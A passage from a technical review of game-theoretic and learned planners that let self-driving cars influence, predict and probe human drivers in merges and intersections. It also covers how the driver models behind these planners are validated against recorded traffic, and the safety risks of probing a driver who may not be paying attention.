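The paper reports the last result as a 25% reduction in error. This is squared error, so the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by about 13%. The game accounts for only 5 of the 25 percentage points, and the rest comes from modeling how drivers differ and change.

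The estimated angle seems to reflect what a driver is doing at the moment more than a personality trait. In one recorded merge, a driver looks egoistic while refusing to make room, more prosocial about three seconds later when dropping back, and egoistic again after the other car has merged. The angle therefore helps predict the next few seconds but gives little warning of whether a driver will yield. In a simulated merge, the estimate was also unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other.

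A low angle might also reflect inattention and not selfishness, because this method has no separate variable for attention.

### What the car's reward includes

Schwarting and colleagues suggest that designers could also give the car itself a prosocial angle. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes a narrower rule, which charges the car only for making the driver worse off. The paper works with costs, which the car tries to minimize:

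```
C_R     = C_self + λ · C_court
C_court = max(0, C_H − C_alt)
```

C_self is the car's ordinary cost, based on factors such as safety, speed and comfort. C_H is the human's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost the human could have had in some alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between C_H and C_alt counts in the car's objective. Because of the max, reducing the human's cost below C_alt does not improve the car's objective any further. This reflects evidence from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

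In the merge table, the driver gets 3 if the car waits and 1 if it moves in, so moving in lowers the driver's reward by 2. With that loss weighted by λ, the car's reward is 3 − 2λ for moving in and 1 for waiting, so the car moves in if λ is below 1 and waits if λ is above 1. In the paper's simulations, cars with a higher λ also left a larger gap when they merged ahead.

The choice of alternative can matter as much as the weight. The paper considers a world without the car, one where the car does everything it can to help the human, and one where it carries on as before. All three lead to the same result when the car changes lanes in front of a human who wants to keep a steady speed. The results differ when a human wants to turn right into the path of an approaching self-driving car. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the car gets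 no extra penalty for going first. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the self-driving car is penalized for delaying the human, and it yields.

A high weight can produce odd behaviour. In one simulation, a stationary vehicle blocked the car's lane while a human driver was approaching in the opposite lane. The car reversed to stop a vehicle behind it from pulling out in front of the human. According to the paper, this may not be practical on real roads.

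There is some evidence that people drive courteously in this sense. The researchers fitted two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 of 153 recorded lane changes, then used each function to plan the other 53. The plans made with the courtesy term were closer to what the drivers did. But the researchers warn against simply copying λ from human drivers, since people may want a car to be more considerate than they are.

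The courtesy term also depends on the driver model. If the driver's modelled objective includes speed, comfort and distance but not alarm, the term does not penalize the car for frightening someone.

Designers can also reward the car for improving traffic as a whole. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) wanted self-driving cars to form platoons, in which they follow each other more closely than they could follow a human driver. A self-driving car can close the gap only when it is directly behind another self-driving car, so the order of the vehicles affects how many fit on the road.

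Their example has vehicles of length 4 that normally keep a gap of 30, or 11 within a platoon. If half the vehicles are self-driving and the order is random, each vehicle takes up 29.25 on average:

```
random order:  0.5² · 11 + (1 − 0.5²) · 30 + 4 = 29.25
one platoon:   0.5 · 11 + 0.5 · 30 + 4 = 24.5
```

Gathering the self-driving cars into one platoon reduces this to 24.5, so the road holds about 19% more vehicles. Lazar and colleagues prove that ideal ordering can at most double capacity compared with random order, and with these distances the gain is limited to about 20%. Under a standard traffic formula, in which delay rises with the fourth power of the ratio of traffic to capacity, the 19% increase would halve congestion delay.

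To reach such an arrangement, the self-driving cars first move to their assigned lanes, relying on human drivers to slow down and make room. They then use Sadigh's method to get humans out of lanes reserved for self-driving cars, slowing down in front of a human until the human changes lanes. Finally, the self-driving cars in any remaining mixed lane form a platoon. In simulations with 20 vehicles on two lanes, capacity was mostly between the levels expected for random order and for ideal order. The human drivers were simulated, and Lazar and colleagues warn that differences between real people could have a large effect.

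The courtesy term would penalize the braking that this system relies on. The driver behind loses time so that others can travel faster, and the designers have to decide whether that is fair.

### Planners published since 2025

Newer planners often take their first guess about other drivers from a neural network trained on recorded traffic. These networks are good at forecasting, but many forecast each vehicle without considering what the self-driving car might do. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use such forecasts as the starting point for a game. Their method, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), works as follows:

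1. An existing rule-based planner called SPDM proposes 128 paths for the car over the next four seconds, including lane changes.
2. A network called LAformer predicts five possible paths for each surrounding vehicle and gives each one a probability.
3. The car reweights its proposed paths. Paths that conflict with the likely paths of other vehicles lose weight relative to the rest, while progress and comfort count in a path's favour.
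4. Each of the other vehicles then reweights its own paths in the same way, although only conflicts count for them.
5. After ten rounds of this, the car takes its best path.

No new paths appear during the game. Each round only changes the weights, by the rule

```
new weight = old weight · exp(c · R)
```

where R is the path's reward and c, between 0 and 1, is the planner's confidence in its game-based predictions for that vehicle. Suppose the network gives the driver behind an 80% chance of holding speed and a 20% chance of braking, and holding speed incurs a collision penalty of 1.5. With c = 1, one round raises the probability of braking to about 53%. With c = 0.2, it rises only to about 25%.

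BIBeR sets c by comparing each vehicle's actual motion with the network's original prediction and the game's prediction. If the network's prediction has been more accurate, c falls and the car drives more cautiously. This deals with a weakness of Sadigh's method, which keeps predicting a response however often the driver fails to give one. But the planner still needs time to observe the driver, and it lowers c only after a prediction has begun to fail.

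Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on real recordings, and on interPlan, a set of harder situations that includes 30 lane changes in traffic. They compared it with SPDM alone, which assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. One set of simulated drivers followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, and another was controlled by a network called SMART, which the researchers consider more humanlike. Higher scores are better.

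| Situations | Simulated drivers | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| interPlan lane changes | SMART | 63.40 | 70.03 |
| Hard nuPlan scenarios | SMART | 75.01 | 75.72 |
| Ordinary nuPlan scenarios | SMART | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| interPlan lane changes | Simple rule | 84.07 | 81.17 |

The paper describes the lane-change result with SMART drivers as an 11% improvement. BIBeR did slightly worse than SPDM in ordinary traffic. It also did worse on lane changes among rule-following drivers, although a variant that first used constant-velocity predictions to remove proposals scored 84.53 on those lane changes.

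SPDM's score on the same lane changes fell by more than 20 points when SMART drivers replaced the rule-following ones. That drop is about three times BIBeR's gain over SPDM, so a planner's score can depend more on the simulated drivers than on the planner. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simple rules in popular simulators poorly reproduce how much individual drivers vary.

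The lane-change gain with SMART drivers came mainly from safety margins. BIBeR scored 86.67 for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, compared with 66.67 for SPDM. Its score for avoiding collisions was 3.3 points higher, equivalent to one scenario in thirty. It made slightly less progress, and its comfort score was 73.33, compared with 93.33 for SPDM, which suggests that it changed lanes less smoothly.

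BIBeR normally updates the car first, so that the other vehicles adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues updated the car last, performance dropped significantly, and the system behaved more like a planner that only reacts to forecasts. The car therefore keeps some of the leader's advantage, even though BIBeR is designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium. The software was too slow to replan ten times a second, but the researchers expect a more efficient version to be fast enough.

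*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prediction network to generate several possible reactions from the surrounding vehicles for each action the car is considering. The planner then weighs the expected value of its objective function and the risk of a collision. The car can also probe when a situation is uncertain. In simulation, this was safer and more efficient than forecasting first and planning afterwards.

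Huang and colleagues keep the game but let each driver have one of several hidden types, such as aggressive or conservative. The car looks for a plan that does well on average over the types the others might have. They showed that, under some minor assumptions, a computer can solve this game as a single optimization problem and split the work between processors, which makes it fast enough for real-time planning. They also assume that everyone on the road assigns the same probabilities to everyone else's type, which is unrealistic to expect of a human driver who has only just noticed the car.

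In other recent work, the car tries to change the driver's mind about who should go first. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) treats leading and following as intentions. A follower prepares for the worst the other party might do, and so tends to yield. A leader goes ahead, expecting the other party to yield. Both parties can intend to lead, and either can change role during the encounter.

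The modelled human watches the car, estimates whether it is leading or following, and tends to adopt the opposite role. The controller uses this model to plan in two stages. It assumes that the human will keep the same role for a short first stage and may then switch, depending on what the car did during that stage. The human can lead or follow in each stage, so the controller considers four possible futures. It chooses the plan with the highest expected reward among those with at least a 98% probability of keeping a safe distance.

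He and colleagues simulated two cars approaching an intersection without traffic lights, where the first to reach a line has right of way. Both cars started about 20 metres away at about 4 m/s, with some random variation for the human's car. In 1,000 runs with a human who initially intended to lead, the persuasive car arrived first 87.8% of the time. A car that used the game without planning to persuade never arrived first. No run ended in a collision.

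These results assume that the human always switches when the car's behaviour suggests it. When the simulated human switched with a probability of 0.3 but the car still assumed 1, the car went first in 78.1% of runs. The human seems to get a new chance to switch at each update, which would explain why such a low probability made so little difference. The test didn't include a human who never switches, which is how a driver who hasn't noticed the car would behave.

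The controller was far more sensitive to its own estimate of the switching probability. With the estimate set to 0.98, the car went first in 78.9% of runs, but at 0.95 it never did, even though the simulated human would always have switched. He and colleagues attribute this to the 98% safety requirement. A car can hardly be 98% sure that a stranger will give way, so with a realistic estimate this controller would probably wait almost every time. Relaxing the requirement would make it more persuasive, but would also increase the risk it takes with drivers who don't respond. He and colleagues leave tests with real people for future work.

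## Checking the driver model against recorded driving

In simulations by He and colleagues, the persuasive car went first in 87.8% of encounters, but the simulated human changed roles by the same rule the car used to predict the change. Many simulated tests of interactive controllers are circular in this way. They show that the software solves its planning problem, but they would give the same result even if no real driver behaved like the model.

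In the earlier example with one number for each side, a car that plans for an attentive driver gets its predicted score when tested with a simulated attentive driver, however often the designers repeat the test. The simulation would not reveal that real drivers respond too weakly for the push to be worthwhile.

The problem also occurs outside driving. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), software agents that had learned to work with partners like themselves did much worse with human partners. Learning the driver model from recordings doesn't remove the circularity. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) predicts other vehicles' reactions with SMART, the network that drove some of the simulated traffic in the BIBeR tests. If SMART also drove the traffic in a test of this newer planner, the predictions would fit that traffic much better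 than they fit people.

### Replayed drivers and reactive drivers

Designers can test the car without a driver model by replaying recorded traffic around it. The nuPlan simulator does this in a mode that *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) calls non-reactive. Other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories whatever the car does. If the car enters a gap that a real driver would have widened, the replayed vehicle hits the car. *BARK* (2020), which presents a simulator for comparing driving software, reports that most driver models failed to coexist with replayed vehicles unless they were tuned first. Replay can also make the car look better than it is, because a driver who braked for someone else in the recording brakes again at the same moment and opens a gap that the car did nothing to create.

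In nuPlan's reactive mode, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other vehicles. It sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. These vehicles do react, but only to what is ahead of them in their lane. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced them with vehicles controlled by a network trained on recorded driving, and ran the same planners again. These are the scores on the harder set of scenes:

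| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, which itself builds on the IDM | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner, learned from data | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF, learned from data | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| The recorded human's own trajectory | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The planner that shares a formula with the IDM traffic ranked first in that traffic but fell behind both learned planners when the traffic changed. The last row shows the trajectory a real person drove in the same scene. It scored below 70 among IDM vehicles, so the IDM traffic probably behaved differently from the original traffic.

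The new ranking may be partly circular too, because learned planners are now tested in traffic driven by a learned network. The test also favors planners that follow the recording, because the network controls only the vehicles that interact most with the car and the rest replay the recording. In ordinary scenes, PDM-Closed still scored slightly higher than Diffusion-Planner, with 90.62 against 88.46.

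A recording cannot fully show how a driver would respond to an interactive controller, because it contains only one response to one action. The controller needs to know what the driver would have done if the other car had acted differently. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that giving a learned predictor the car's planned action as an input does not establish how people would respond to an action that nobody took. Recordings can still show that a driver model predicts ordinary driving incorrectly.

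### A procedure for testing the driver model

*A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) proposes testing the driver model by itself before anyone puts the controller in a car. The procedure has three steps, followed by a verdict.

1. **Choose the situations.** Use recordings of ordinary traffic, preferably filmed by drones or roadside cameras, because drivers who know about a recording may drive differently. Extract every example of a manoeuvre the controller has to deal with, such as all lane changes to the left. Picking examples by hand, or keeping only vehicles above a certain speed, would remove the variety that the model has to cope with.
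2. **Compare the choice of manoeuvre.** Put the model in each situation and assign what it does to exactly one category, such as changing lanes, following, colliding or leaving the road. Behaviour that people never show in these situations counts as an error and goes no further.
3. **Compare the moment-to-moment control.** For each remaining manoeuvre separately, compare the model with people on measures that research on drivers has found informative, such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead.
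4. **Decide what counts as failure.** Find the largest departure from human behaviour with which the controller can still drive safely and acceptably. This limit differs between controllers, so a model may be good enough for one and not for another.

The second step catches errors that would not show up in an average distance. A predicted path may be only about a metre from the real one and still run into a car in the next lane.

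The merge from the previous section shows how to set the limit in the last step. The highest acceptable probability that the driver would hold speed was about 15% with the small crash penalty and 0.2% with the large one. A model that wrongly predicts braking in one encounter out of ten would be within the first limit but about 50 times over the second. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 comparable encounters with no wrong predictions of braking.

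### How Sadigh's driver model did

Siebinga and colleagues applied the procedure to a driver model they rebuilt from Sadigh and colleagues' equations and code. They found 5,581 single lane changes to the left in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and estimated a separate set of reward weights for each one.

The estimation failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. In nearly all of these, the algorithm seems to have been moving towards a positive weight on departing from the preferred speed, which would reward the driver for going too slowly. For the other 3,279, the researchers put the simulated driver back in the scene used to estimate its weights and gave it the exact future movements of every other vehicle.

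| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in the lane and followed | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The simulated drivers who stayed in their lane tailgated. Those who did change lanes had an average time gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 for people, and they closed on that vehicle much faster than people did, relative to the distance left.

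Many of the collisions occur because the reward function surrounds every vehicle with a penalty area of fixed size and shape. A person who moves into the left lane near another car enters that car's penalty area, and the algorithm can only fit this behavior by giving collision avoidance a low weight. The simulated driver uses the same low weight. It has no reason to enter the penalty area on the left, so it stays in its lane, and it has little reason to brake for the slower vehicle ahead. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that more data would not fix this, and suggest replacing the distance-based penalty with one based on the time left before a collision.

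The test helped the model by giving it a familiar scene and perfect knowledge of the traffic, but the simulated driver planned only five frames ahead, or 0.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. Few lane changes bring any benefit that soon, so a longer horizon might have prevented some of the errors. The test also concerned drivers who change lanes themselves, while a merging controller mostly needs to predict whether drivers already in the lane will make room. We therefore can't infer from the 40% figure how often Sadigh's controller would mispredict a driver in a merge. The test does show that weights learned from real driving can produce a simulated driver who crashes, which is reason enough to run such a test before trusting the model.

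### Who changes speed first

A leader-follower controller also assumes that the car acts first and the driver responds. *Choose Your Game Wisely* tests how often human-driven vehicles interact in this order, using 11,879 encounters between pairs of vehicles from six sets of recordings. In each encounter, at least one vehicle departed from a steady speed much more than it normally did.

For each vehicle, the researchers computed the speed it would have kept on its route without the encounter, allowing for bends and stop lines. A speed change begins when the vehicle's actual speed differs from this by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. If both vehicles' changes begin within 0.4 seconds of each other, the encounter is concurrent, which fits simultaneous play. If one begins earlier than that, the encounter is sequential. A leader-follower game would also require a stable order, which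 a sequential encounter has if the order reverses at most once.

Across all kinds of encounter, 34–59% were concurrent and 34–55% were sequential. The order was stable in 80–100% of the sequential ones. The table gives the figures for merges. Its last column is the share of merges that were sequential multiplied by the share of those that had a stable order.

| Recordings | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Sequential with stable order |
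|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 32% |
| highD | 63 | 44% | 48% | 46% |
| inD | 92 | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| rounD | 258 | 51% | 45% | 43% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 31% |

The stable order is less impressive than it sounds because the typical encounter lasted two to three and a half seconds, which leaves little time for the order to reverse twice.

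The vehicle that changed speed first also may not have caused the other's response. In about 41% of the cases the researchers could assess, the second vehicle made a new change of speed within two seconds of the first one's change. In the rest, it had already begun to change speed. This calculation leaves out vehicles that showed no response, so the share of all drivers who respond must be lower. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is fast for a driver who has to notice a change and move a foot to the brake. Some of these drivers had probably anticipated the other vehicle or were reacting to something else, such as a queue ahead.

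At most, roughly a third to a half of the merges have timing that fits a controller that always leads. Those figures include merges in which the vehicle already in the lane changed speed first, so a merging car that always led would have had the roles reversed. Concurrent merges don't refute the leader-follower game, though, because Sadigh's modelled driver knows the car's plan in advance and could start braking just as the car moves. The measurements also cover only speed, so they don't capture a car's drift towards the lane line at a steady speed. The researchers limit their conclusions to the timing of visible behaviour and make no claim about how drivers decide.

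### How two people settle a merge

Unlike recorded driving, an experiment lets researchers control conditions such as where the vehicles start. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people drove towards a point where two roads merged. They saw the road from above and controlled only their speed. Nobody had right of way, and each pair would have collided if neither driver had reacted. The starting positions and speeds largely explained who went first. A driver was more likely to go first with a head start, and less likely when approaching faster than the other.

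This suggests checking the car's starting position before accepting that its controller can lead other drivers. If the car starts behind them, they will probably expect it to give way, and a plan that depends on their braking is more likely to fail.

The participants also held a constant acceleration and changed it at a few key moments, whereas someone who always chose the best response would adjust their speed continuously. Siebinga's 2024 dissertation, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, criticizes existing controllers for what it calls the one-way interaction assumption, that the human responds to the car while nothing responds to the human.

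Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, offer an alternative in which neither driver leads. Each simulated driver has a plan, watches how the other vehicle moves, and estimates the probability of a collision. The driver makes a new plan only when this risk exceeds a personal limit or has stayed below a second, lower limit for some time. Drivers who tolerate more risk do little and leave the other driver to adjust, as happened in several of the human pairs.

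In 990 simulated merges, the model had 29 collisions and left an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 28 collisions and 4.5 metres in the same number of human merges. The researchers had fitted each driver's risk limits to the same merges, so this close match shows that the model can describe these 18 people, but not that it can predict how others would drive. The model also occasionally failed in a way that people didn't, with both simulated drivers braking for each other until one stopped completely.

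### Fitting a game to drivers at an intersection

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) tested predictions for drivers whose data had not been used to fit the model. They modelled traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., as a Nash game between up to six vehicles. They described each driver with ten numbers, including a preferred speed, a delay in perceiving others, and weights on smooth driving, keeping a gap and avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic.

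To fit these numbers, the software picks values for one driver, solves the whole game, and measures how far the simulated vehicles are from the real ones at each moment. It then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which values to try next. It tries 28 sets of values for each driver in turn, then goes through all the drivers a second time.

After fitting, the simulated vehicles were on average 1.00 metre from the real ones. For 96 vehicles that the researchers had left out of the fitting, the error was 7.42 metres. For these vehicles, the model used average driver values for each type of manoeuvre and was not given their end points or arrival times. Supplying the end points and arrival times cut the error to about 2.5 metres, so most of it came from missing information about how far each vehicle would travel. Predictions were more accurate over the short times that matter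 most to a controller, but three seconds ahead they were still off by 2.45 metres on average, about half a car's length.

The researchers also compared a Nash game with a variant in which each driver plans around fixed predictions of the others. For vehicles with others nearby to interact with, the Nash game reduced the error from 8.09 to 7.62 metres, or about 6%. For the remaining vehicles, it made almost no difference. Drivers therefore seem to anticipate each other, although the gain in accuracy is modest. They didn't test a leader-follower game, so the result doesn't show that a Nash game describes drivers better than a leader-follower game would.

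A more serious problem with this kind of validation is that the recordings barely tested the weight on avoiding conflicts. For 71% of the vehicles tested, changing this weight made no real difference to the fit, because vehicles on crossing paths had rarely come close enough for it to matter. Sadigh set this kind of weight by hand to separate attentive from distracted drivers. Khakpour and colleagues then simulated 93 tighter encounters, with both vehicles following the game. With a weight of 100, 43% ended in a collision. Raising it to 1,000 and giving smooth steering more weight cut this to 12%, and a larger penalty for contact eliminated the collisions. None of these changes made the predictions for recorded traffic worse, so ordinary recordings couldn't distinguish settings that led to collisions in 43% of the simulated encounters from settings that led to none.

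### Whether frequent replanning makes up for a rough model

The driver model may not have to be accurate, because the car carries out only the first fraction of a second of each plan before observing the traffic again and replanning. In support of this, Distelzweig and colleagues report that the strongest nuPlan planners that reason about other vehicles still assume those vehicles will keep a constant velocity, and that planners with more elaborate predictions of reactions had not driven better. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model needs to be accurate only about behaviour that affects whether the interaction succeeds. A simple model may be enough for following another car, but merging requires a more detailed one because people signal their intentions and respond to other people's signals.

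Even a car that replans ten times a second can take nearly two seconds to distinguish a driver who is about to yield from one who never will. Suppose the car moves over expecting the driver to brake at 2 m/s². A tenth of a second after the braking should have begun, a driver who isn't braking is only 0.2 m/s faster than predicted and one centimetre further on. The standard in *Choose Your Game Wisely* requires the speed difference to exceed 0.3 m/s for 0.4 seconds, which takes about 0.55 seconds in all. The driver also needs time to react before any braking begins. Khakpour and colleagues' median estimate of this delay is 1.3 seconds, although their data determine it only loosely. By the end of both periods, a car drifting sideways at 1 m/s has crossed half a lane. Replanning a hundred times a second would hardly shorten the wait, since most of it is the driver's reaction time.

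Replanning therefore works well when a driver brakes a little less than predicted, but badly when the driver was never going to brake. Similarly, in the tight encounters at the simulated intersections, the vehicles replanned every half second and predicted each other with the same game, but 43% still collided under the original settings. This was mainly because those settings put too little weight on avoiding conflicts, and replanning with the same weight did not fix the problem.

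The direction of a model's error also matters. A constant-velocity forecast tends to make the car wait too readily, while a best-response model tends to make it expect too much cooperation from other drivers. Markkula and Dogar warn that a model that makes people look too well-behaved can make a car drive less defensively than it should. The success of constant-velocity planners on nuPlan is therefore weak evidence that a rough driver model is good enough for a car that plans to influence other drivers, especially since INTERACT improved most on earlier planners in the scenes with the most interaction.

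Designers can measure how much error a controller tolerates by running it against simulated drivers who depart from its model by known amounts. *BARK* tests planners in this way by giving them increasingly inaccurate predictions. A planner that searches through many possible futures still crashed when its prediction model was inaccurate. For a merging controller, the most useful test would include drivers who brake late and drivers who don't brake at all.

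## Finding out whether the other driver is paying attention

A car that relies on another driver to brake needs to recognize drivers who won't. *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, by Sadigh and colleagues, describes how a car can choose actions that show whether a model of an attentive driver or a distracted one better fits the driver beside it.

### Updating a belief

Sadigh and colleagues write ϕ for the driver's hidden state and b(ϕ) for the car's belief about it. Each time the driver acts, the software updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

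```
new b(ϕ) ∝ b(ϕ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, ϕ)
P(u_H | x, u_R, ϕ) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H; ϕ))
```

The sign ∝ means the software rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. In the second line, an action becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls, so an action that would earn a low reward for an attentive driver but a high one for a distracted driver is evidence of distraction.

In the lane-push game from earlier, u_R is how far the car pushes into the driver's lane. Suppose the driver's speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 1 − 0.5u_R for an attentive driver or 1 − 0.1u_R for a distracted one. If the car doesn't push, the mean is 1 for both. Any speed the car observes is then as likely from an attentive driver as from a distracted one, so the car can't learn which kind of driver it has met, however long it watches.

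After a push of 0.5, the models predict 0.75 and 0.95. If the driver's speed turns out to be 0.95, it matches the distracted prediction exactly and is two standard deviations from the attentive one:

```
P(0.95 | distracted) / P(0.95 | attentive) = exp(0.2² / (2 · 0.1²)) = e² ≈ 7.4
```

An even belief therefore moves to 7.4/8.4, or 0.88, in favour of "distracted".

The next table repeats this for other pushes, assuming the driver does exactly what the correct model predicts. Its last column gives the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(ϕ) log b(ϕ), which measures uncertainty. With two states, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the state is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely.

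| Push | Difference between predicted speeds | Odds for the correct model | Belief in the correct model | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.1 to 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 | about 3,000 to 1 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

Small pushes reveal very little about whether the other driver is paying attention. A push of 0.1 is best for a driver known to be distracted, but it moves a belief of 0.5 only to 0.52. A car that cautiously treats every driver as distracted therefore gets almost no evidence when that assumption is wrong.

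The strength of the evidence depends as much on the assumed variation between drivers as on the size of the push. If the standard deviation of that variation were 0.2, the same observation after a push of 0.5 would favour "distracted" by only 1.6 to 1.

Reaction time can also cause errors. The model assumes that an attentive driver responds at once, but a real one needs time to react. If the software treats every reading as fresh evidence, two readings of 0.95 a tenth of a second apart raise the odds that the driver is inattentive to about 55 to 1, even if the driver is attentive and about to brake. The car then backs off, which is at least the cautious response.

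### Rewarding the car for learning

To make the car seek out informative reactions, Sadigh and colleagues add the fall in entropy to its reward at each time step:

```
r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal
```

The term r_goal is the ordinary driving reward, including the penalty for collisions, and λ sets the weight of that reward. The car doesn't know how the driver will respond, so it computes the best response of an attentive driver and of a distracted one, then averages the two outcomes, weighted by its current belief about which type the driver is. When the software adds up the reward over the planning horizon, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving only the difference between the entropy at the start and at the end. The car then searches for a plan as before, using the same gradient and replanning after every step.

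In principle, the car shouldn't need a separate reward for learning. Its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it must choose a series of actions while part of the state is hidden. In an exact solution, knowledge would have value only because it improves later driving. To find that solution, the software would need the best action for every combination of traffic situation and belief, and each of these depends on all the situations and beliefs that could follow. No method can do this in a reasonable time for continuous positions, speeds and steering. Sadigh and colleagues mention one research group that solved a full POMDP for a robot working with a person, but only with discrete states and actions. Other planners estimated the hidden state from whatever the person did, and nothing in their design favored probing.

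The entropy term makes probing possible, but it can make the car sacrifice more driving score than the information is worth. In the lane-push game with an even belief, a push of 0.3 gives the best expected driving score. Knowing the driver's state for certain would improve the score of the next push by only 0.02 on average. With λ = 1 and entropy in bits, the car pushes by about 0.8, which lowers its expected driving score by 0.125. It would need at least seven more pushes with the same driver to make up that loss. With λ = 10 it pushes by about 0.54, still further than it would push a driver it knew to be attentive.

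Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. They claim that their method estimates the driver's state better, but not that it solves the POMDP better. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) also looks at the car's own driving reward, reports that probing improves efficiency, and extends the method to estimating what drivers intend to do.

### Where the distracted driver came from

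The belief can only be as accurate as the two driver models it relies on. Sadigh and colleagues adjusted the collision-avoidance weights of one generic driver by hand, so the distracted model is not based on data from distracted people. They point out that designers could instead learn separate reward functions for attentive and distracted drivers by recording people while measuring their attention directly. They acknowledge that a reward function for each state may be hard to obtain and may be inaccurate.

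Other researchers have modelled inattention as missing or late information. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) assumes that drivers who look away expect other vehicles to keep the speed they last saw. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front brakes at 3 m/s² while the driver behind looks at a phone for two seconds. The gap shrinks by 6 metres, but the driver behind thinks it hasn't changed.

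In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020), an attentive driver judges whether a car is entering the lane by the position of its front corner, while an inattentive or aggressive driver judges by the position of roughly the middle of the car. If this is right, a nudge that puts just one corner over the line could distinguish the two kinds of driver well, whereas a small push in the lane-push example reveals almost nothing. The right size for a probe therefore depends on how distraction affects a driver, which designers can't find out by adjusting weights.

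A driver's attention also changes over time. In *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022), simulated drivers switch between attentive and distracted, and some are more prone to distraction than others. Sadigh and colleagues' method assumes that the driver's state stays fixed during the encounter, although they acknowledge that it may change. If an attentive driver has a 10% chance of looking away in any second, the chance of the driver looking away within three seconds of a successful probe is 27%.

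### Three probes in simulation

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three situations with a simulated driver who followed either the attentive or the distracted model exactly. They compared the probing car with a passive one, which planned only to avoid collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver did.

On a motorway, the probing car nudged into the neighbouring driver's lane. An attentive driver might respond by speeding up or slowing down. When the driver was behind it in the same lane, the car braked slightly to test whether the driver would keep a safe distance. At an intersection it inched forward, which makes an attentive driver slow down but not a distracted one. The optimizer found all three probes without being programmed to use them. In the same situations, the passive car kept to its lane, drove straight on or stayed where it was.

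In every situation, the probing car ended up with the more accurate belief, while the passive car sometimes mistook attentive drivers for distracted ones or the reverse. As in the example, probing helped because it tended to make attentive and distracted drivers behave more differently, especially after braking and at the intersection.

This test was circular, like those discussed earlier, because the simulated driver came from the controller's own models. The comparison also favored the probing car, because the passive car had no reason to go near the driver. A car that needs to merge will provoke a reaction anyway, and might learn nearly as much without probing. The probing car's estimates were also more accurate in a simulator study with eight people.

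### Why an informative probe is dangerous

A probe creates a situation that an attentive driver would react to. If the driver doesn't react, the car has gained useful information, but it is now close to a driver who isn't responding to it.

Suppose the driver is 15 metres behind the car at the same speed, and the car probes the driver's attention by braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds. If the driver does nothing, the gap shrinks by 4 metres and the car ends up 4 m/s slower than the driver. The driver is still catching up after the car releases the brake, so the car has to accelerate. At 2 m/s², it takes another two seconds to match the driver's speed, and the gap shrinks by another 4 metres, leaving 7 of the original 15.

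A probe has to last long enough for an attentive driver to react and leave the car enough room to recover if the driver doesn't. Braking for only one second would use up 2 metres, but an attentive driver might not respond in that time, because Khakpour and colleagues' median estimate of drivers' reaction time was 1.3 seconds.

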